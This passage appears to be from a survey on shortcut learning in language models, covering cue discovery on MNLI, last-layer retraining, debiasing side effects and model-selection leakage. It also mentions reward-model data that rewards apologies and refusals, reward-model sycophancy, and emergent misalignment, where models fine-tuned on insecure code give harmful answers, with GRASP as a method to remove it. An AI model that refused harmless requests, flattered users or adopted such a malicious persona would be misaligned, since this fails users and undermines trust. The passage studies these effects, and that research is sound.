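To check whether a model uses a cue, the program first examines the counterexamples. If BERT predicts "contradiction" unusually often for hypotheses that contain a negation word but aren't contradictions, it may be using the word. Both BERT and RoBERTa showed this pattern for all ten cues. But sentences with a cue can also differ from other sentences in many other ways, so the decisive test compares each sentence with an edited version of itself.

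GPT-4o makes a small edit that should remove the cue and preserve the correct label. The Python test confirms that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the intended answer. The program counts the cue as a shortcut if these edits lower the model's probability for the associated label by more than 3 points on average and the drop is significant at the 0.01 level.

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Change for BERT (points) | Confirmed for |
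|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Shared words exceed half of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.2 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.1 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.6 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
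| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.1 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
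| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

BERT therefore uses nine of the ten cues by this standard, and RoBERTa uses six. Ravuru and Srivastava correctly note that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it, but the last row, which they cite, is poor evidence for this. Removing that cue changed BERT's probability more than removing two of the confirmed cues did, and the result fell short of significance with only 27 pairs. They estimate that the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size.

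Most of the ten cues are also variants of overlap, negation or length. When several occur in one example, GPT-4o tries to remove them all at once, so each figure is an upper limit on what that cue contributes.

An edit can also pass the Python test without removing the cue. In one accepted example, the premise says that temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, and the hypothesis says that neither Hindu nor Buddhist ones may, "because no one knows this construction style". The edited hypothesis says that they "cannot" because the style "is unknown". "Cannot" is still a negation, but the test's word list includes "can't" but not "cannot". Such edits could make the measured change understate how much BERT relies on negation.

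Other errors seem rare. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, half from MNLI and half from a dataset of online comments, and found that 94 had kept the correct label. Rewording could still lower the model's confidence even when it doesn't remove a cue. Edits of the same size that leave the cue in place would show how large that effect is.

### Using a word is not always a mistake

The same procedure confirmed no shortcuts on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. The proposed cues were words like "excellent" and "terrible", and 13 of them occurred often enough to test with BERT. Removing them changed BERT's probabilities by an average of 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDB. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because such words express the opinion that the model is meant to classify.

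That explanation doesn't quite fit the test. An edit that deletes "excellent" but keeps the review positive has to leave or add other praise, so a model that relied entirely on words of praise could still give the same answer. The experiment was run only once, and it shows only that BERT doesn't depend on one particular word.

CivilComments, the dataset of online comments, gave the opposite result. The task is to decide whether a comment is toxic, and the known shortcut is to treat mentions of certain groups of people as a sign of toxicity. Six of the ten cues that UNMASK found contain words for religion, race or sexual orientation. But the largest effect came from derogatory words like "idiot" and "stupid", which are real evidence of toxicity. Removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points in one run. The edits measure whether a model uses a word, but not whether it should,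 which again depends on the task.

### Retraining only the output layer

Once a cue has a name, developers can use it to build balanced training data. UNMASK does this with Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), a method from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson's *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They argue that a network that follows a shortcut has often learned the task features too, but its output layer gives the cue too much weight.

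Their evidence comes from training a network on a version of the Waterbirds photos in which the background always matched the bird. The network classified only 38.4% of the worst group correctly when the background was misleading, but 94% when they replaced the background with plain gray. It had learned to recognize the birds, even though the background usually determined its answer.

DFR has four steps:

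1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the output layer and freeze everything below it.
3. Take equally many examples from each combination of label and cue.
4. Train a new output layer on these examples.

Suppose one number in the network's last vector is +1 or −1 depending on the cue, another is +1 or −1 depending on the task feature, and the old output layer gives them weights of 3 and 1. Whenever the two disagree, the cue determines the prediction. In the balanced data the cue is right only half the time, so giving it weight doesn't improve a new output layer's predictions.

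| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, DFR | Average, ordinary | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| MNLI (negation) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

On MNLI, DFR recovers most of the gain that Sagawa and colleagues achieved with cue labels for the whole training set, but it needs cue labels only for the validation data.

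The method fails if the network never learned the task feature or lost it before the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues found the first problem in Shah and colleagues' images of digits and vehicles, when the digit predicted the label perfectly. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) addresses the second problem by training the new classifier on features from all layers, which raised worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

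A third problem arises when a single unit in the network responds to both the cue and the task feature. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested DFR on photos of skin lesions, where colored patches appeared only next to benign lesions. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%. Some of the units that the new output layer relied on responded to the lesion in one photo and to the patch in another, and changing a unit's weight can't separate the two.

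### Code in place of group labels

DFR still requires knowing which examples contain the cue. Delzer and Bender (2026) studied image classifiers in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* and concluded that labeling the groups by hand is often infeasible. The automatic tool they tried worked poorly with complex features and very small groups.

UNMASK's Python tests can do this labeling for text. Each confirmed test divides every label's examples into those with the cue and those without, which makes six groups for MNLI. The program takes the same number of examples from each group and pools them across all confirmed cues.

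On CivilComments, DFR with these groups raised BERT's worst-group accuracy to 71.8%, compared with the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached with hand-made labels. The ordinary models also differed, so the gain was 12.9 points with these groups and 14.5 points with hand-made labels. This is still a good result because UNMASK had no labels for the groups of people mentioned, and none of its tests were for "male" or "female". Building the groups from the ten words most associated with a label, all of them insults, gave only 64.8%.

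A different debiasing method worked best on MNLI, as these averages over three BERT runs show. The method in the last row is product of experts with extra weight on rare combinations of cue and label.

| Training | HANS | MNLI, worst group | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| DFR | No gain | 37.9% | 71.8% |
| DFR groups, whole network retrained | 56.8% | 68.6% | 67.0% |
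| Product of experts | 63.8% | 71.3% | 66.0% |
| Product of experts, group weights | 65.0% | 73.2% | 64.7% |

The 12.6-point gain on HANS is again due in large part to the weak baseline. However, accuracy on entailed examples stayed above 97%, so, unlike in several earlier experiments, the model did not simply answer "not entailed" more often. On non-entailed examples of lexical overlap, accuracy rose from 10% to 55%, with a standard deviation of 19 points. RoBERTa's overall HANS score rose from 74.5% to 78.6%.

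Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the reversal to the kind of cue. In CivilComments, the cues are mentions of groups and point mainly to one label. BERT's last layer already separates toxic comments well, so reweighting that layer is enough. In MNLI, the cues are spread over three labels and partly concern how two sentences relate. A new output layer can't fix this if the lower layers didn't encode that relation, but product of experts retrains the lower layers.

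On CivilComments, product of experts seems to over-correct, weakening the link between identity and toxicity so much that the model misses more abuse. Compared with models debiased using simpler cue lists, it was more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones for all eight groups of people.

The explanation for MNLI is less certain, because Kirichenko and colleagues did improve BERT's worst-group accuracy on that dataset by retraining only the output layer. They balanced one cue using validation data, whereas UNMASK balanced nine at once using data the network had already trained on. DFR was also unstable when Ravuru and Srivastava followed the original recipe more closely, with MNLI accuracies of 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7% in three BERT runs. The choice of data may therefore explain part of the failure.

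### What a proposing model can miss or already know

UNMASK can find only cues that can be expressed in a line of code. A model can also learn topic, tone and writing style as shortcuts, but these usually can't be expressed that way.

Its success on MNLI is also weaker evidence of discovery than it appears, because researchers have written about overlap and negation in MNLI since 2018, and GPT-4o's training data may include their papers. The prompt itself gives word overlap and length ratios as examples of properties the code may check. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, proposed nine of the same ten cues, but its training data may include the same papers, and it was given the same examples. In He and colleagues' terms, part of the additional information needed for debiasing comes from what the language model has already learned about superficial patterns.

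### Cues in reward-model data

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, contains answers marked "chosen" or "rejected". It appeared in 2025, after GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's training data is unlikely to have described the benchmark's particular cues. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first two stages of UNMASK on each part of the benchmark.

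| Part | Cue in the answer | Usually | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.1 |
| Safety | Apologetic words | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Safety | Refusal, after a request involving personal information | Chosen | 161 |
| Math | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Markdown headers | Chosen | 2.8 |

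In a sixth part, on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate cues was significant. Some cues in the table are partly legitimate, since refusing is often the right response to an unsafe request. But a reward model that learned to prefer apologies in general would also favor refusing harmless requests. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test a reward model here, so they found cues in the data but did not show that a model uses them as shortcuts.

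In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five strong reward models and found biases related to length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models also favored the styles of particular language models, and the order of the answers affected them. A simple correction inside the trained model reduced some of these biases, but others persisted.

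*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) describes a search that comes closer to separating mistakes from valid preferences. A language model proposes possible biases in plain words, and the search keeps those that the reward model favors but a separate language model, acting as judge, does not. The search can therefore miss biases that the judge shares. It found that a leading reward model from the company Skywork often gave higher scores to answers with extra spaces between the words.

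*RewardExplainer* (2026) used 50 pairs of answers to identify six patterns that a reward model seemed to favor, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Fine-tuning on data aimed at these patterns then improved three reward models on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general performance.

### Removing a direction without naming it

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, look for the unwanted pattern in a model's weights instead of its input. Their main example is emergent misalignment, in which a chatbot fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They attribute this to how the data were made, since every example reads as if a malicious programmer had written it and the model learns that persona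 along with the task. It would be hard to write a line of code that detects such a pattern.

Their method, GRASP, uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights frozen and learns a small update Δ*W* for each of many weight matrices. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. For each Δ*W*, compute the pair of unit vectors *u* and *v* that accounts for the largest part of the update (its top singular vectors). Treat the direction *uv*ᵀ as the unwanted pattern.
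3. Discard the updates and fine-tune again from the start. At each step, replace the gradient *g* with *g* − ⟨*g*, *uv*ᵀ⟩*uv*ᵀ, which removes the part that points along that direction.

The original weights keep their component along *uv*ᵀ, which the task may need. The model just doesn't learn to rely on that component more.

Step 2 finds the right direction under three assumptions. The unwanted signal has to push every example the same way, the task has to be varied enough to spread over many directions, and the unwanted signal has to be much stronger than the task signal. Let *s* and *m* be the average strengths of the unwanted signal and the task signal, and *r* the number of directions over which the task spreads. With enough data, the match between the direction found and the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least about

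1 − 2*m* / (*s*√*r*)

If the unwanted signal is five times as strong as the task signal and the task spreads over 16 directions, the match is at least 0.9. If the two signals are equally strong and the task spreads over four directions, the lower bound on the match is 0, so no match is guaranteed.

| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted effect | Ordinary | GRASP | Task score, ordinary → GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
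| Insecure code | Misaligned answers | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% → 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 → 2.28 (out of 5) |
| Right-leaning posts on finance | Rise in right-leaning answers about politics | 13.7 points | 6.1 points | 0.77 → 0.99 (out of 5) |

In the first two rows, the task score measures how well the model learned the intended bad behavior. On insecure code, GRASP also beat methods that used labeled examples of misalignment. The last row is less impressive than it looks because the model had scored 1.69 on financial content before any fine-tuning.

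GRASP's assumptions fit a persona that runs through a whole dataset better than they fit the cues in MNLI, where only some hypotheses contain "not" and different cues favor different labels. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues did not test GRASP on data like MNLI. GRASP also always finds a top direction, even if that direction is the task itself. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that developers inspect the direction before removing it, but a pair of vectors is much harder to interpret than a line of Python.

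### Rewriting the training texts

*RAZOR* (Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2024) rewrites the data rather than changing the model, also without naming a cue. It represents each text by its words and their positions, giving more weight to words that are rare in the rest of the dataset. A text's shortcut score is one minus its average similarity to the texts with a different label. GPT-3.5-Turbo writes several new versions of the highest-scoring texts, keeping their labels, and the version with the lowest score replaces the original. The process repeats until texts with different labels are as similar as possible on the surface.

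In a sample of 500 claims from FEVER, rewriting reduced occurrences of "no" and "not" by 36% to 40%. BERT's accuracy on an adversarial version of the test rose from 64.1% to 66.7%, with standard deviations of one to two points. A BERT model trained on rewritten SNLI scored 74.1% on MNLI, compared with 70.2% without rewriting, but those scores varied by about three points between runs.

MNLI also shares many cues with SNLI, so a higher score on MNLI doesn't show that the model relies on them less. Accuracy on SNLI's test set rose too, from 91.7% to 93.2%, although removing cues from the training data should not help on a test set that still contains them. The rewriting may have improved the training data in some other way, for example by varying the wording. It could also add new cues, since Proebsting and Poliak found that language models leave strong cues in the hypotheses they write for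 a given label.

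## What debiased models learn instead, and what test scores can show

A higher score on a challenge set shows that a model gets more examples right where one cue misleads. The model may have learned more of the task, switched to another cue that happens to work on the challenge set, or become more reluctant to give one of the labels. That reluctance accounts for part of the HANS gain that Sanh and colleagues reported. These explanations are hard to tell apart in natural text because nobody has a complete list of the cues in a dataset like MNLI.

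### Six tasks with a hidden cue

Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, built six datasets and planted cues in them. Every example is a pair with one of two labels. In three of the tasks, the pair is two lists of ten numbers. Depending on the task, the model has to decide whether the first list starts with the larger number, whether its first five numbers have the larger sum, or whether the first five numbers of either list add up to a multiple of 7, 11 or 13. The other three tasks are in English and involve synonyms and antonyms, statements with "and" and "or", and pronouns.

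Each dataset has one cue that debiasing targets and one that it doesn't. In the dataset of paired number lists, the targeted cue is a "1" somewhere in the pair for one label and a "2" for the other. The untargeted cue is the position where the two lists match, which is last for one label and second-to-last for the other. The bias model uses only the targeted cue.

To measure how much BERT relies on a cue, Ravichander and colleagues tested it on examples where the cue is unrelated to the right answer and recorded how often it gave the label the cue points to. A value of 0.5 means the cue has no influence, and 1 means BERT always follows it. Each arrow in the table goes from the result with ordinary training to the result with reweighting, and all figures are averages over five runs.

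| Task | Targeted cue | Hidden cue | Hidden cue, product of experts | Hidden cue, confidence regularization | Accuracy without cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger first number | 0.99 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 94.5% → 94.0% |
| Larger sum | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.61 → 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 83.0% → 80.1% |
| Divisibility | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.69 → 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 49.9% → 49.9% |
| Synonyms | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.75 → 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 67.6% → 67.1% |
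| "And" and "or" | 0.85 → 0.49 | 0.64 → 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 100.0% → 99.7% |
| Pronouns | 0.92 → 0.47 | 0.73 → 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 50.2% → 51.1% |

Reweighting and product of experts removed the targeted cue's influence and increased the hidden cue's influence in all six tasks. Confidence regularization increased the hidden cue's influence in three tasks and reduced it in the other three, although Ravichander and colleagues describe the increase as consistent. Confidence regularization also left more of the targeted cue's influence in place, with a value of 0.68 on pronouns.

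After debiasing, BERT still can't resolve the pronouns, and its answers now follow the hidden cue every time. A challenge set for the targeted cue would make the pronoun result look like a success, because accuracy where that cue misleads would rise from about 8% to 53%.

Part of the increase may arise because the measure averages over examples with and without the targeted cue. Suppose BERT follows the targeted cue whenever it is present and the hidden cue otherwise, and half of the test examples with the hidden cue also contain the targeted one. In that half, BERT's answers match the hidden cue half the time, by chance, so the overall measure is 0.75. If debiasing removes the targeted cue's influence, the measure rises to 1.00 even though BERT has learned nothing new about the hidden cue. The results for synonyms and pronouns are close to this pattern, so debiasing may have exposed a shortcut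 that BERT had already learned. Either way, more of BERT's answers depend on the hidden cue after debiasing.

### When the task is out of reach

BERT did no better than chance on divisibility and pronouns before or after debiasing, so it had no knowledge of those tasks to use instead of the shortcut. Ravichander and colleagues repeated the experiment without the hidden cue to see whether a model would learn the task without shortcuts. With reweighting, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 95.5% on the larger-first-number task and stayed near 50% on divisibility and pronouns. It fell on the other three tasks, for example from 99.9% to 90.0% on "and" and "or".

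Models differ in which skills they can learn. The conclusions also held for DeBERTa-large, a stronger network, but T5 had already scored 90% on WinoGrande's pronoun problems. Debiasing a model that can resolve pronouns might give a better result.

The training data matters too. On the synonym task, wrong labels made models trained normally or with confidence regularization rely more on the targeted cue, and made models trained with the other methods rely more on the hidden one. Larger datasets made product of experts and reweighting more effective. Deleting every example with the targeted cue worked worst when the cue was common, because few examples remained.

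These datasets contain at most two cues, and the bias model captured one of them exactly. A weak learner might capture both, and debiasing would then discourage reliance on both. For a bias-agnostic method, the hidden cues are those the weak learner does not capture.

### Cues that become easier to read

Researchers can also look for a cue in the model's internal representation. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov froze each model and trained a probe, a linear classifier that receives the model's vector for a sentence pair and predicts whether the pair contains a given cue. For word overlap, the probe predicted whether every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Half of the probe's examples had the cue.

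A probe can reach high accuracy by memorizing, so they also measured how many bits it takes to transmit the yes-or-no answers to someone who already has the vectors:

1. Send the first block of answers at one bit each.
2. Train the probe on the answers sent so far.
3. Use its predictions to encode the next block. An answer to which the probe gives probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits, or 0.15 bits if *p* is 0.9.
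4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all the answers are sent.

Compression is the number of answers divided by the total number of bits. A higher value means the probe learns to predict the cue from fewer examples or predicts it better. The overlap data from MNLI have 18,542 training examples, so a compression of 3.2 corresponds to about 5,800 bits and 4.9 to about 3,800.

The HANS columns give accuracy on non-entailed examples. All the models are versions of BERT trained on MNLI, except those in the first two rows, which were not fine-tuned.

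| Model | Compression, word overlap | HANS, lexical overlap | Compression, subsequence | HANS, subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pre-trained only | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Product of experts, frozen TinyBERT | 3.6 | 63.5% | 3.9 | 13.2% |
| Confidence regularization, small random sample | 4.6 | 53.2% | 4.3 | 18.4% |
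| Focal loss, frozen TinyBERT | 4.8 | 75.3% | 4.6 | 45.9% |
| Focal loss, TinyBERT trained alongside | 4.9 | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |

Every debiased model did better on HANS than the ordinary one but also made the cue easier to read. With focal loss, raising γ from 1 to 4 increased compression. This is the best evidence that debiasing causes the increase, because only the strength of the debiasing changed.

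The link between robustness and compression is less certain across methods. Mendelson and Belinkov calculated seven correlations, one for each combination of cue and dataset. Six were positive, and the seventh, for negation in MNLI, was −0.26. But each covers only six to eight models, and none is statistically significant at the 5% level. On SNLI, two models debiased with a small-sample weak learner did better on HANS than the ordinarily trained model, even though overlap was slightly harder to read from them.

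Debiasing might make a cue more readable because a network has to detect a cue to discount it. With the focal loss at γ = 2 or more, for example, the network can lower its loss by learning the overlap rule in reverse, which requires representing overlap. Learning the intended task could also make overlap more readable, since a model must match up the words of two sentences to detect that the doctor and the lawyer have traded places. Mendelson and Belinkov did not test either explanation. They found that compression barely changed for most of nine general sentence properties, such as tense, so debiasing doesn't seem to make all information easier to read.

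A probe may be able to read a cue that the model doesn't use, because the probe is a new classifier with its own weights, and the model's output layer may give the same information no weight. Mendelson and Belinkov add that readable cues aren't always bad, because a model needs information about negation to understand a sentence. To test whether a model relies on a cue, Ravichander and colleagues instead changed the input and examined the model's answers. Ravuru and Srivastava also changed the input, by editing cues out of sentences, and found that product of experts had reduced BERT's reliance on them by 52% on average, with large differences between runs.

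### Other datasets can share the cue

Many studies test a debiased model on another dataset for the same task. The cues in the training data may work there too, although the test seems fairer than a challenge set because nobody designed the dataset around one cue. *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether question answering datasets share cues in this way.

They measured reliance on seven cues. One is the distance in words between the answer and the nearest word from the question, which is often short in SQuAD. For each cue, they split SQuAD's validation questions into two groups, such as those with a short distance and those with a long one. They repeatedly drew 800 questions from each group and recorded how often the model's answer was exactly right. Their measure of reliance, called prediction bias, is the gap between the low end of the better group's results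 and the high end of the worse group's, or zero if the two ranges overlap. They set the dividing line between the groups where the gap was largest.

Some questions are harder for everyone, so Mikula and colleagues calculated the same gap for human annotators. People were 13.6 points worse on questions with long answers, about the same as BERT-base at 12.5, so that gap isn't evidence of a shortcut. But for word distance, the gap was 8.6 points for BERT and 0.3 for people.

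They then trained RoBERTa-large on four datasets and measured the gaps on the same SQuAD questions.

| Trained on | Distance from question words | Similar wording in question and answer | Number of names of the right type |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| AdversarialQA | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| NaturalQuestions | 3.6 | 0.0 | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | 5.2 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| (People) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

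Models trained on NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA also did better when the answer was close to words from the question, so a model that relies on this cue could do well on those datasets. Some performance gaps were larger for the SQuAD-trained model than for people. Of the alternative training datasets, only AdversarialQA, whose questions people wrote to fool a model, reduced all of these gaps.

*Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) gives further evidence of a shared cue. It measured how easily models learn three shortcuts from data in which each one works. The answer's position in the paragraph was the easiest to learn in both SQuAD and NaturalQuestions, except for RoBERTa on SQuAD. But Mikula and colleagues found no gap for answer position in most of their models, so a cue that is easy to learn in selected data may matter little in the full dataset.

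They also debiased BERT-base against six of the cues, one at a time. Oversampling repeats examples from the smaller group until the groups are the same size. The last column is the average over AdversarialQA, NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA.

| Training on SQuAD | Average gap for the targeted cue | Average accuracy on the worse group | Change in F1 on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.7 | 75.1% | – |
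| Oversampling | 2.9 | 74.4% | −0.5 |
| Learned-mixin+H | 2.3 | 71.6% | −5.3 |
| Confidence regularization | 4.6 | 76.1% | +2.3 |

The method that reduced the gap most did worst on other datasets, and the one that barely reduced it did best. When confidence regularization targeted word distance, F1 on NaturalQuestions rose by 7.5 points even though the gap for that cue grew from 8.6 to 9.7, so less reliance on the cue can't explain the improvement.

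A model can also close the gap by getting worse on the easier group, which helps explain the result for learned-mixin+H. For answer length, its gap fell from 12.5 to 0.9, far below the human gap, while accuracy on the harder group rose by only 1.4 points. Averaged over the six cues, accuracy fell even on the harder group, so the low gaps reflect lower accuracy as well as less reliance on shortcuts.

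### Tuning puts knowledge of the cue back

Mikula and colleagues used the word-distance cue to choose the settings for learned-mixin+H and confidence regularization. Both methods then did best on average on other datasets when they targeted that cue. Learned-mixin+H lost 1.3 points of F1 when it targeted word distance and 8.0 when it targeted answer length. Settings that work for one cue can evidently be poor for another, so choosing them on a challenge set gives the method information about the cue that the set tests.

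Clark and colleagues did this openly in both of their studies. In 2019, they chose the entropy penalty using the test sets themselves. Their 2020 paper, *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, used separate development examples from the same shifted distributions as the tests. For MNLI, they used a hypothesis-only classifier to select hard examples from the matched and mismatched sets, then tuned on the matched examples and tested on the mismatched ones. Using separate examples prevents a setting from fitting the individual test examples, but tuning on them still reveals which kind of cue the test will penalize.

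Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, show how much such information can help. They studied VQA-CP, a dataset of questions about images, which Clark and colleagues had also used. Its designers divided the data so that answers common in training are rare in the test set. For example, if most training questions beginning "Is there a" have the answer "yes", most of those in the test set have the answer "no".

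One of their baselines doesn't use the image. It counts how often each answer follows each of 65 question openings in the training data, then picks answers at random, favoring the rare ones. It got 83% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 73% for learned-mixin+H, and 49% of the number questions, compared with 31%. It scored almost zero on all other questions.

They also trained a network with a penalty for giving the right answer when a question was paired with the wrong image. The table compares two strengths of the penalty. The last column shows results on questions held out from the training set, where the cues still work.

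| Method | Test, all questions | Test, yes or no | Test, neither yes/no nor number | Held-out training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.8% | 43.0% | 44.0% | 64.7% |
| Penalty of 5 | 51.2% | 75.1% | 46.0% | 59.3% |
| Penalty of 12 | 55.4% | 83.9% | 44.2% | 54.2% |
| Random, favoring rare answers | 31.8% | 83.3% | 0.0% | 24.4% |

Anyone tuning on overall test accuracy would choose the penalty of 12. It gives higher accuracy than the penalty of 5 on yes-or-no questions, where reversing the training pattern works, but lower accuracy on questions that are hard to guess. It also lowers accuracy on held-out questions by more than 10 points relative to ordinary training. Researchers usually retrained each method on a more balanced dataset before reporting its in-distribution accuracy, which hid most of this loss. Measured that way, the loss was under 3 points.

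HANS is harder to exploit in this way, because a model that reverses the overlap rule gets the entailed half wrong. But a study that reports results only on the non-entailed examples, or tunes on them, lacks this protection.

Recent studies still use information about the cue to select models. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares methods by selecting the model with the best worst-group accuracy for each one, including methods that train without group labels. This treats the methods equally, but it doesn't show how they would do if nobody knew the groups.

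Even with the right labels, model selection can fail when a group is tiny. Delzer and Bender describe image data with only two validation examples from a minority group. A model with a 50% chance of getting each one right has a 25% chance of a perfect score on that group. Among ten such independent models, the chance that at least one scores perfectly is 94%.

To select a model honestly, developers would have to fix every setting before looking at the final test. They could use only in-distribution data and ordinary labels, as Utama and colleagues did when they chose weak learners by accuracy and confidence. In 2019, Clark and colleagues suggested using a development set whose shift is related to the test set's but different, though none of their datasets had one. They came close in 2020, when they tuned on cues in the hypothesis and kept the same settings for HANS. Their 3.4-point gain on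 HANS is therefore better evidence of how their method handles an unfamiliar cue than their 2-point gain on the hard examples. Teney and colleagues also recommend testing the same trained model on in-distribution and shifted data, and tuning the baselines as carefully as the new method.

### Why no method works without an assumption

Better selection can't remove the need for outside knowledge. Suppose a dataset has two possible labels and two features, A and B. Each feature points to the right label in 90% of the examples, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 examples, the counts are:

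| | B is right | B is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A is right | 81 | 9 |
| A is wrong | 9 | 1 |

Swapping the names A and B leaves the table unchanged, so we can't tell from it which feature is the task and which is the cue. More examples would only make the same proportions more precise. A method that prefers A must be using something other than how well the features predict the label, such as how complicated A is.

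*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to features that differ in reliability. It assumes that the data come from several sources, and that the task feature has the same relation to the label in all of them while the cue's reliability varies. In its example, feature A predicts the label correctly 75% of the time overall and feature B 85%, and two different processes produce exactly the same mixed data.

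| Process | Feature | Right in source 1 | Right in source 2 | Right in the mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is the task | A | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| | B | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| B is the task | A | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| | B | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Someone who knows the source of each example can look for the feature that is equally reliable in every source. Mixing the sources removes that information. Lin and colleagues prove that, for any such mixed distribution in which the cue is related to the label, another process could have produced the same data with a different task feature that includes part of the original cue. No method can therefore identify the task from inputs and labels alone, however much data it has.

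They tested this on two image sets of handwritten digits colored red or green. In one set, the label depends on the digit's shape and color is the cue, and in the other the roles are reversed. In the test images, the cue points to the wrong label 90% of the time.

| Method | Knows the sources | Shape is the task | Color is the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failures | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
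| Inferring the sources | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Learning from failures gives more weight to examples that a biased network gets wrong, so it resembles the weak-learner methods. Like ordinary training, it relied on color in both sets. The third method, which uses a biased model to infer the sources, relied on shape in both. Each of these methods did well on one set and badly on the other. Only invariant risk minimization, which looks for a classifier that works equally well in every source, did well on both.

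Lin and colleagues show that related information, such as when or where each example was collected, can replace full source labels if the cue's reliability varies with it. MNLI records the genre of each premise, but in every genre the workers wrote one hypothesis for each label. If the cues are about equally reliable across genres, knowing the genre won't help.

The theorem doesn't imply that bias-agnostic methods fail in practice, only that each one needs an assumption that the data can't confirm.

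| Method | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Small weak learner, Mixed Capacity Ensembles | The cue is simpler than the task, so a small network captures mainly the cue |
| Weak learner with few examples, Just Train Twice | A network learns the cue earlier than the task |
| Classifier on BERT's third layer | The cue is readable in an early layer |
| AFLite | A linear classifier can read the cue from stored embeddings |
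| GRASP | The unwanted signal pushes every example the same way and is stronger than the task signal |
| UNMASK | A language model can propose the cue and express it as a line of code |

The assumption behind known-bias methods is explicit. For example, *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) combines a model's predictions on versions of an input in which the shortcut has been edited. One limitation it lists is that the shortcut and its possible values must be known.

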